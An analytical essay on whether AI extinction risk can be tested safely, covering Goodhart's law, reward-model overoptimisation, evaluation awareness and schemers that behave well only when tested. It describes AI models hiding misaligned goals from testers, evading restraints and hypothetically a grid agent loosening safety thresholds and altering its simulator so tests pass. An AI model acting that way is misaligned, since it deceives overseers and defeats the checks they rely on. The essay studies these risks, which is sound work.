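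## The case that the risk could be real and still escape every safe test

A bet on whether an AI will misbehave can settle something only if the danger appears on a small scale before it becomes irreversible. It might not appear that way, so a theory of AI risk could be true without any safe observation revealing it, even if everyone reasoned about it honestly.

### A hypothesis nobody should test directly

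*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction, which it calls the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". This version is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so someone can accept it and still think that no AI will ever optimise that hard. The paper doesn't propose a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to kill everyone, and it takes no position on whether even the weak version is true.

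No observation could falsify the weak version as currently worded. If a very powerful AI pursued a goal and humanity survived, a defender could say that the AI had not pursued the goal far enough, or that the goal was one of the few exceptions that "virtually any" allows. Kovarik and colleagues say they kept the wording loose on purpose, and they leave a formal definition to later work.

Stating the hypothesis more precisely wouldn't make it safer to test. We shouldn't test it by building the AI it describes unless we are already confident that the hypothesis is false. Less direct experiments also tend to require powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask what a theoretical model would need to contain for us to learn anything from it.

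They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. An accurate model of the flight would show who is right, but it might need calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented. A cruder model could still help if it included the factors in Bob's argument, which are the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's motion, and the flight time. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless here, however precise it is otherwise. Even a model that includes all three factors may not be good, since it could still leave out the Moon's diameter.

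Kovarik and colleagues then apply the method to a four-step argument for their hypothesis, which they consider representative of those in the literature:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives an unrestrained AI an incentive to disrupt its environment, because it can take apart almost anything there for resources.
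3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their environment. People would also object, which gives the AI a reason to remove them first.
4. Restraints fail against a sufficiently powerful AI, because the real world offers many ways around them.

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could promise a human great power for carrying out its instructions, upload its code to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It could also discover something its designers had never thought of, such as a way to "hack" the person supervising it.

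Each step implies a requirement for an informative model. Human concepts can't be basic parts of the model, so one in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty in step 1. The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually everything, and some outcome must represent human extinction. The model must also give the agent at least one way around restraints, such as other agents who respond flexibly, a way to copy itself, restraints that are part of the environment, or dynamics that the designer didn't know about.

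Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. The model's builders must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. If researchers want to prove theorems with the model, an outstanding team of experts must also be able to find strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal.

### Why a solvable model tends to leave out the danger

A small example shows how these conditions conflict. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes a grid of 10 by 10 squares. An agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal, and some squares contain deadly lava. Anyone can solve a grid like this. Let V(s) be the smallest number of moves that leads safely from square s to the goal. Then V is zero at the goal, infinite on lava, and everywhere else

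V(s) = 1 + the smallest V(s′) among the squares s′ that one move can reach

A computer can apply this rule repeatedly until the numbers stop changing, which gives the shortest safe route and proves that no shorter one exists.

But the grid lacks everything the four-step argument is about. "Lava" and "goal" are basic labels, so specifying a safe goal is trivial. The agent can't dig up a square or use it for anything. There are no people who could die or be persuaded, and the agent can't copy itself or tamper with the rules of movement. A proof that the agent always behaves safely on this grid would therefore be no evidence against the argument.

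Suppose we repair one defect by letting the agent turn any square into floor, lava or rubble. The grid now has 3¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A problem this large can still be soluble, because mathematicians can often exploit its regularities. But we still have to add inhabitants whose welfare depends on complicated patterns of squares instead of a label, and restraints that the agent could get around, and each addition makes a proof harder.

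The real world meets every condition except solvability. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that any model that meets the other conditions may also have to be highly complex. If theory is too hard and experiments are too dangerous, current scientific methods could be unable to show whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

They offer this as a possibility and don't prove it. Their examples show that a model can fail one condition while meeting others, but they don't rule out a solvable model that meets them all. Researchers might still find one, just as people eventually invented calculus. As they point out, an environment too complex for proofs can also still be useful for experiments. Researchers may also be able to split the argument into parts and study each in a simpler model. For example, laboratory measurements of over-optimisation are relevant to what happens when a goal is slightly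 wrong, and they don't require simulating humanity. But separate studies can't establish that the parts would hold true together in one real system.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experiments on real AI systems will also miss the danger. Their book distinguishes an earlier period, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, from a later one, when it could succeed if it tried. Researchers can safely test alignment methods only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work in the later one.

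In an online supplement quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to testing a coworker before making him dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of your town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so you would learn little from his good conduct about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had real power, but they would need a theory of how it thinks to know whether the simulation had worked, and nobody has tested such a theory on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with some space probes, but only when they understand very well what they are doing.

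*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post by an alignment researcher, argues that this picture is too "binary". AI capabilities have so far grown continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. An AI might match a leading human hacker, later a leading team, and only after that a powerful state. In the post's version of the story, the coworker actually governs a town, then a province, and then a country. To take everyone by surprise, successive AI systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expects to see increasingly large failures along the way, so that if disaster came, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

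The critic also calls the binary view "anti empirical". Any success in aligning present systems comes from the time before, so it seems no such success could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds.

The first reply under the post says that gradual progress doesn't close the gap. At some point failures start killing people instead of teaching them, and methods developed before that point still have to work after it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds it unclear why there would be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI too powerful to stop, and suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sharp jump in intelligence. They don't need that assumption, because an AI's opportunities, like a person's, can change overnight while its abilities stay the same.

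However, a gap doesn't show that alignment methods will fail to cross it. As one commenter observed, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Someone who expects failure has to explain why a new opportunity would change an AI's behaviour, and how the AI behaves when given smaller opportunities may provide evidence about that.

Another commenter described a situation in which safe tests could miss the risk. A schemer is an AI system that covertly pursues a misaligned goal while it appears aligned. Suppose schemers above capability level X can reliably hide, and AI systems can take over at level Y. If Y is far above X, researchers can study only schemers below X, which may be unrepresentative because they hide badly. If X is close to Y or above it, researchers should keep catching schemers until takeover is nearly possible. The critic is in effect betting on the second case, while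 Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the first.

Whether an AI attempts a small rebellion also depends on how patient it is. Let p be its chance of success if it rebels now, and q the chance that its goal will prevail if it waits. If a failed rebellion ruins its prospects, it does better to rebel now only when p is greater than q. Suppose p is 10 per cent. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has a different goal might put q at 5 per cent and rebel. If it expects later models to share its goal, q might be 50 per cent, and it would wait. Commenters raised both cases. The prediction that there will be no warning therefore requires the auxiliary assumption that successive AI systems are something like allies. Researchers can investigate this assumption by checking whether models have similar goals and help one another to preserve them.

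When the critic asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations, one person said it would help if models almost never failed safety tests that were within their abilities, or if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly simple language model, works. But they added that such results probably wouldn't change their overall view. Another commenter feared that companies would patch each visible failure just well enough to keep using the model, and that the remaining misalignment would be harder to detect. That could happen, but pessimists still have to say what good behaviour would count against their theory.

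### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a schemer behaves well in 99 per cent of tests and an aligned system in all of them. One clean test then favours alignment by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which is hardly any evidence, so the two systems are close to observationally equivalent.

Santos-Grueiro states the problem as a theorem with three assumptions: testers observe behaviour in a limited set of situations, an AI system can respond to cues that it is in a test, and two possible systems behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Both systems are then equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so no analysis of those results can distinguish them, and more results from the same tests won't help.

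The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs of systems are, or whether ordinary training would ever produce a schemer. Santos-Grueiro did show that a language model can behave in the necessary way, but did so by deliberately training it to. Standard training on examples was enough to make a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and behave differently without that signal.

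The lava grid illustrates the same thing. In 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava, but in real use they appear only half the time. An agent that avoids lava and an agent that follows guardrails will perform equally well in the tests. Without guardrails, the second agent would walk into the lava out of ignorance, not because it was scheming. Agents with identical test results can therefore have an ordinary weakness or a hostile plan, so even a later failure wouldn't prove that there had been a plan.

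### Why silence has to count for something

Defenders of a theory of scheming may reasonably say that good behaviour is weak evidence against it. But if bad behaviour would support the theory, good behaviour must count against it at least slightly. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, which requires a person's belief before a test to equal the average of their possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each result is.

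Suppose someone gives a theory of scheming a probability of 0.5. They expect a model to misbehave in a test with probability 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.1 if its rival is true. The overall chance of misbehaviour is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2.

- If the model misbehaves, belief in the theory rises to 0.15/0.2 = 0.75.
- If it behaves well, belief falls to 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44.
- The average is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.5.

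Belief rises by 25 percentage points in one case and falls by only about 6 in the other. This is legitimate because the result that raises it is a quarter as likely as the result that lowers it. If belief stayed at 0.5 after good behaviour, the average belief after the test would be 0.55. This person would then expect, before seeing the evidence, to be more convinced tomorrow on average, and so should already be more convinced today.

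The AI researcher Alexander Turner used this rule in 2024 to question MIRI's growing confidence. He was answering defenders who, in his experience, denied that MIRI's theory had been falsifiable all along. The rule also applies to optimists, so anyone who finds a year of polite chatbots reassuring has to agree that a year of hostile ones would have been alarming.

A series of clean tests is more reassuring if the tests are independent. If they are, ten clean results in the example above multiply the odds in favour of the theory by (0.7/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.08, and belief falls from 0.5 to about 0.07. But suppose that under the theory 30 per cent of models misbehave in every test and 70 per cent in none, while under the rival the figures are 10 and 90 per cent. Then belief falls to 0.44 after the first clean test and stays there, because the other nine add no information. A model that hides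 well in one test will probably hide well in a similar one, so the second calculation seems closer to the truth for a schemer facing near-identical tests. Years of good behaviour are therefore more reassuring if they cover very different situations.

### How often models recognise a test

A schemer that can't tell a test from real use has to behave well all the time or risk getting caught, so it matters whether models can tell. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5.

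The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model in the study scored highest, and Anthropic's three models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test without being prompted, provided the models answered honestly. Their real transcripts came from public sources, so the scores may differ somewhat for the conversations companies actually handle.

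Models also say they suspect a test without anyone asking. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model did this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned, because the model said too often that it was being tested. In Mayo's terms, the evaluator decided that a good result would not have come from a severe test.

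A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. Both findings could be correct if what a model says about a test is a poor guide to what influences it. Together, they make it hard to infer scheming from a high awareness score or honesty from a model's silence about being tested.

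More realistic tests would give models fewer cues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this helps:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the most that the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and real use. I is the amount of information that the cues carry about which situation the system is in, measured in units where a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. If I is zero, the system can't behave differently in the two situations. If I is 0.02, V can still be as large as 0.2, so an action that occurs in 1 per cent of tests could occur in up to 21 per cent of real cases. Testers have to remove 99 per cent of the information to make the limit on V ten times smaller.

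According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most important cue is a real opportunity to take over, and no safe test can include one. A very cautious scheming AI might treat every other situation as a possible test, and it would then do no harm in ordinary use either until the opportunity arrived.

### What could tell a schemer from an aligned system

Two systems that behave alike may still differ internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that in six models, a simple statistical classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. An aligned model may also notice that it is in a test, so this doesn't identify schemers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025) that comes closer. They trained a model to behave differently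 when it recognised a test. When they then adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. Such an adjustment should change a schemer's behaviour but not an aligned model's, so the two explanations make different predictions.

The adjustment has to target the right thing, though, and Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers still don't know how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment instead of a superficial habit. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that an AI's internals may change a lot as it approaches superintelligence.

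Researchers can measure how well a detection method works by trying it on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, like those of Hua and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro. Suppose investigators examine a mixture of ordinary and sabotaged models without knowing which is which, and their method flags 90 per cent of the sabotaged ones and 5 per cent of the others. If the method then clears a new model, someone who thought it 50 per cent likely to be a schemer should lower that estimate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or just under 10 per cent. That is far stronger evidence than an ordinary clean test provides. However, this assumes that natural schemers are as easy to catch as artificial ones, and they may be harder if they learned to hide in order to get through training.

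Trends across capability levels could also help test the theory. If models are learning to scheme, misbehaviour in tests should become rarer as they get better at recognising tests, and it should return when researchers disguise the tests or suppress the models' recognition of them. If models are simply becoming better behaved, these measures should make little difference. The critic of Yudkowsky and Soares also forecast that a tendency towards covert misbehaviour would change gradually between model generations and become observable well before superintelligence. These forecasts can fail before anyone builds a superintelligence if they specify the capability level at which they apply.

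### Belief and action

A claim that is hard to test may still be true. One commenter in an online discussion argued that unfalsifiability can't in general be evidence against a claim, because the denial of an unfalsifiable claim is also unfalsifiable. This is wrong in Popper's logical sense, since no observation could contradict "there are white ravens", but seeing a white raven would contradict its denial. The commenter is right about practical testing, though, because an optimist's claim can be as hard to test safely as a pessimist's.

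Another commenter in that discussion thought a hard-to-test claim becomes suspicious only when someone makes it with high confidence. A defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered a similar complaint by imagining someone who, before telescopes existed, proposed a wild idea about the heavens and argued for it poorly. The defender said listeners could fairly say they found the idea unlikely to begin with, but shouldn't count the lack of proof as a further reason against it, because that lack reflects the state of the arguments and not the heavens. The defender allowed an exception for theories that predict evidence we should already have. For instance, if a theory had implied that every AI as large as Claude would be obviously sociopathic, the absence of such AIs would count against it.

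This answers an unfair objection to the theory but gives no reason to believe it. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but also thinks it far too early for sceptics to conclude that they were right, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. A 5 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive amounts to 415 million expected deaths, so a person can support precautions with serious downsides without being nearly as certain as Yudkowsky. The probability still affects which precautions are worth taking, as do the expected benefits of AI. Barnett expects AI to be very good for people now alive, which makes him more hesitant to halt its development.

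If tests can't justify high confidence, theoretical arguments would have to. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used the book's argument to try out a method for assessing safety decisions. They concluded that when uncertainty is extreme, a decision may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments instead of direct measurements, but that those arguments still need a basis in fact.

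That is a demanding standard for an argument with several steps. As with the four layers of safety, being 90 per cent sure of each of Kovarik and colleagues' four steps gives only about 66 per cent confidence in the conclusion. For the four together to reach 99.5 per cent, someone would have to be nearly 99.9 per cent sure of each, and would also have to be practically certain that somebody will build an AI that optimises hard enough for the argument to apply. Neither the theoretical work so far nor the tests on current models come close to supporting that much confidence.

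## Whether Goodhart's law can be made into a measurable claim

Researchers can safely study the over-optimisation of a flawed measure because it already happens in small models. But they first have to turn Goodhart's law from a saying into a falsifiable claim.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Neither version specifies how much pressure causes the failure or how bad it will be, so both are easy to fit to a result after the fact. A standard example of the law is a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect its reward. If it had ridden straight to the goal, a defender of the law could have said that the reward was accurate enough, or that the training was too weak to expose the reward's flaws.

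Goodhart's law on its own is a framework, like natural selection. To get a refutable claim from it, a researcher has to specify in advance the measure, how to check the true goal independently of that measure, how to quantify optimisation, and how progress towards the goal should change as optimisation increases.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

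- In the regressional variant, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- In the extremal variant, the two go together over the usual range but come apart outside it. Longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, but very long ones ramble.
- In the causal variant, changing the measure doesn't change the goal, because the first doesn't cause the second. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information.
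- In the adversarial variant, somebody games the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how officials in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

These variants can predict different results. Suppose a score is the true value plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and both average zero. Then

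expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. The score exaggerates more and more, but the true value never falls. If the true value rises and then falls as the score increases, this simple regressional model is wrong. The extremal variant does allow such a turn.

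### When the objective leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about an AI whose objective includes only some of the things people value, in a world with limited resources. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) summarises the theorem as showing that leaving out the other things people value can, under certain conditions, cause an unbounded loss whatever the method of optimisation.

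Suppose people value a factory's output, x, and clean water, y, and the true value is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Output and water together can use at most 10 units of resources. The factory starts with 2 units of each and 6 units unspent, and an AI maximises output alone.

- At the start, the value is 1.39.
- Once the AI has spent the spare resources on output, x is 8, y is 2 and the value is 2.77.
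- The AI can then only increase output by taking resources from the water. When y has fallen to 0.1, the value is about −0.01, and it has no lower limit as y approaches zero.

If the true value is √x + √y instead, it starts at 2.83 and ends at 3.16 when the water is gone. People would have been better off stopping the AI earlier, but they still end up better off than they started. Leaving something out of the objective is therefore not enough to cause disaster. The omitted thing must also compete for resources with something in the objective, the AI must keep optimising, and the harm must grow without limit as the omitted thing runs out. No experiment can refute a theorem, but researchers can check whether a particular system meets these conditions.

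### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all then at OpenAI, measured the effect directly. They studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

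The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, repeated training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

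With d as the square root of the divergence and R as the gain in gold score, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend partly on the proxy's size. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and the gain is 1.25 standard deviations. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at about d = 2.7, and the gain is 1.36.

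Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and only then tested it up to 60,000. With the illustrative values, the formula predicts that the gain will fall from 1.25 at the peak to about 1.16 at 60,000 answers. The prediction held up, and it was risky in Popper's sense because the formula would have been wrong if the gold score had kept rising or levelled off well above the predicted value. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning curve is weaker, because they chose its formula when they already had the later data.

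One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten candidate answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but this one illustrates that the gold model is only a substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since the experiment can't detect a gap between what the labels score highly and what people want.

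They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because optimisation pushes answers beyond the range on which the proxy was trained, but the curve alone doesn't establish this cause. They didn't expect the adversarial variant, since their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

### Replications and remedies

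*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Its gold standard is GPT-4's judgement of which answer is better. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for either formula. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers can't be the whole explanation.

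Gao and colleagues had found that more training data helped, but not by what rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their theoretical model, which assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Developers who allow more divergence than the data can support therefore risk over-optimising.

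The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Over that range √(ln M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data should increase the peak gain only modestly. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain with noise-free labels, and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a rule based on M itself explained only 57 per cent, but one based on ln M explained 99 per cent. The data therefore clearly rule out rapid growth, but the square root fits better than the plain logarithm only in some cases.

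Combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation in research cited by Aouad and colleagues. However, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem, according to the title of one of those papers. Another approach is to train a new reward model on fresh feedback at intervals. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds would add b d ln k to the reinforcement-learning gain if a and b stayed constant. With the illustrative values, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 3.2 at the same total d. They didn't test this prediction, which can only hold up to some number of rounds.

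The effect has appeared with different models and training methods, and researchers can partly predict its size. But Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or full reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

Whether strong optimisation backfires may depend on how often a measure is enormously wrong, and so on whether its errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Human height is light-tailed, meaning extreme values become rare very quickly, and nobody is ten times taller than average. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

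Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then strong enough optimisation can raise the true value to any level. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, strong optimisation mostly selects answers with huge errors, and their true value is on average no better or worse than that of the starting model's answers.

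Developers often limit a model's KL divergence from its original version to prevent over-optimisation, but this gives little protection when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in x² has an error above x, so that one in a trillion has an error above a million. A model that gave such answers once in 100,000 times would raise its average score by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50.

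Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two real reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of about 13, and this would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, though the study measured only the scores. Kwa and colleagues also think that in practice the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

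Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising in proportion to the measure, even though the correlation between goal and measure fades among the top scores. They call this the benign case. In another example, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so optimising the measure is actively harmful and drives the goal towards its minimum. In this example the harm comes faster when the error's tail is lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse.

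*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. These results turn a universal saying into conditional claims, and experiments can show that the conditions don't hold. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, the gold score should have kept rising if the errors had been independent and light-tailed, or if goal and error had been jointly normal in the way Majka and El-Mhamdi describe. It fell, so neither model seems to describe those proxies, which were probably least reliable where they gave the highest scores.

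### Two general arguments

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to argue for a limit on how far companies optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that training never achieves its objective perfectly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite, and the search for the best settings stops early, and that the objective itself only approximates what developers want. They infer that strong optimisation may well make a system worse by its developers' standards. If the system also tends to protect itself and gain resources, they expect humans to lose control of it.

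The first step is sound but establishes little. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million falls short of its objective, but that doesn't make it dangerous. The argument also requires that optimisation make the error grow in a harmful way. Maier and colleagues argue that there is reason to expect this because human preferences are complex and a measure leaves many aspects of them unconstrained. But they call the harmful case no more than a "plausible default", and the theorems they cite cover only particular probability distributions.

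Maier and colleagues also claim that nobody can know the tails of the error, or the point at which optimisation starts to do harm, before reaching that point. If they are right, we also can't know that the harmful case is the default. The uncertainty could still justify caution, but it makes it hard to say where to limit optimisation. The claim about the turning point can be tested. Gao and colleagues could predict it for different proxy sizes, although only because they had a gold model to check against. If researchers could predict the turning point for a chatbot from small experiments, and careful human judgements then confirmed it, that would count against Maier and colleagues' claim.

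Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove more, but from stronger assumptions. Their AI knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. An AI that acts without any information would do little damage, much as an untrained robot mostly falls over, while a superintelligent AI that maximises a random objective might make the world terrible. They call performance catastrophic if its expected value is below a safety threshold set between the expected values of these two cases, so performance can count as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

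The theorem gives a minimum amount of information about human preferences that the objective must contain to be safe:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about a chosen outcome, using the outcome that is easiest to attain. D grows as the safety threshold rises further above what a random objective would achieve. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and a random objective would achieve 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. If p is one in 10¹⁵, it needs at least 500 terabytes.

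Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be too demanding to meet in practice. They describe an outcome for a coding agent as a full record of future prompts, data and logs, and any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable. But nobody has measured p or D for a real system. The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. Real reward models do generalise. Aouad and colleagues, for example, trained proxies on one set of prompts and improved the gold score on others.

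Marklund and colleagues have a second theorem for groups of outcomes, where outcomes within a group are equally good and different groups are independent. They expect the requirement to remain very large, but this depends on groups being as hard to attain as single outcomes. If an AI could reliably reach even one group, for instance by switching itself off, p would be close to 1 and the minimum requirement would fall to about 4 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out 4 bits being enough, though it wouldn't prove that they are. Researchers could study how well preferences generalise between kinds of outcome, and how reliably agents can bring about a chosen kind.

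The paper also contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about human preferences can be enough to produce an objective that improves on uninformed behaviour, provided that the optimisation is weak enough. Together the theorems describe behaviour that improves and then worsens as optimisation gets stronger, as in the experiments. They don't cover objectives that people keep revising as the AI acts, or most current systems, which developers stop training early and then deploy with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of these systems to future work, because it isn't clear that such systems maximise any objective once deployed.

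### From worse answers to catastrophe

In the experiments, over-optimisation produced worse answers to prompts. With the illustrative values for best-of-n sampling, the gold score would return to its starting level only after about 200 billion answers. Under the formula, the score would then fall without limit. But Gao and colleagues' best-of-n data stop at 60,000 answers, so the formula is not evidence of what happens far beyond that and doesn't test Kovarik and colleagues' hypothesis about goals pursued to the extreme.

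Marklund and colleagues describe a worse, hypothetical case in which a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a serious blackout. The measured curves don't cover an AI that acts on the world, damage outside the task, or interference with the checks people would use to decide when to stop. Extinction would also require the damage to be global and irreversible.

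Defenders of the theory expect the danger to grow with capability, and the experiments offer a small piece of evidence on this. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model could act on the world. A better test would give agents of increasing ability the same flawed objective in a realistic simulation and measure both their scores and the damage they do outside the task. If the theory is right, the more capable agents should eventually do more damage, especially by disabling checks. If the damage stayed flat or shrank over a wide range of abilities, that would be evidence against extrapolating from the measured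 curves to catastrophe.

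## What would count against the claim that AI systems converge on seeking power

An agent with a flawed objective might disable the checks on it because it would score higher without them. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, agents with different objectives would do the same, because checks get in the way of almost any goal. Its defenders cite a philosophical argument, a mathematical theorem and a growing number of experiments, but these support different claims.

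### What is useful and what agents will do

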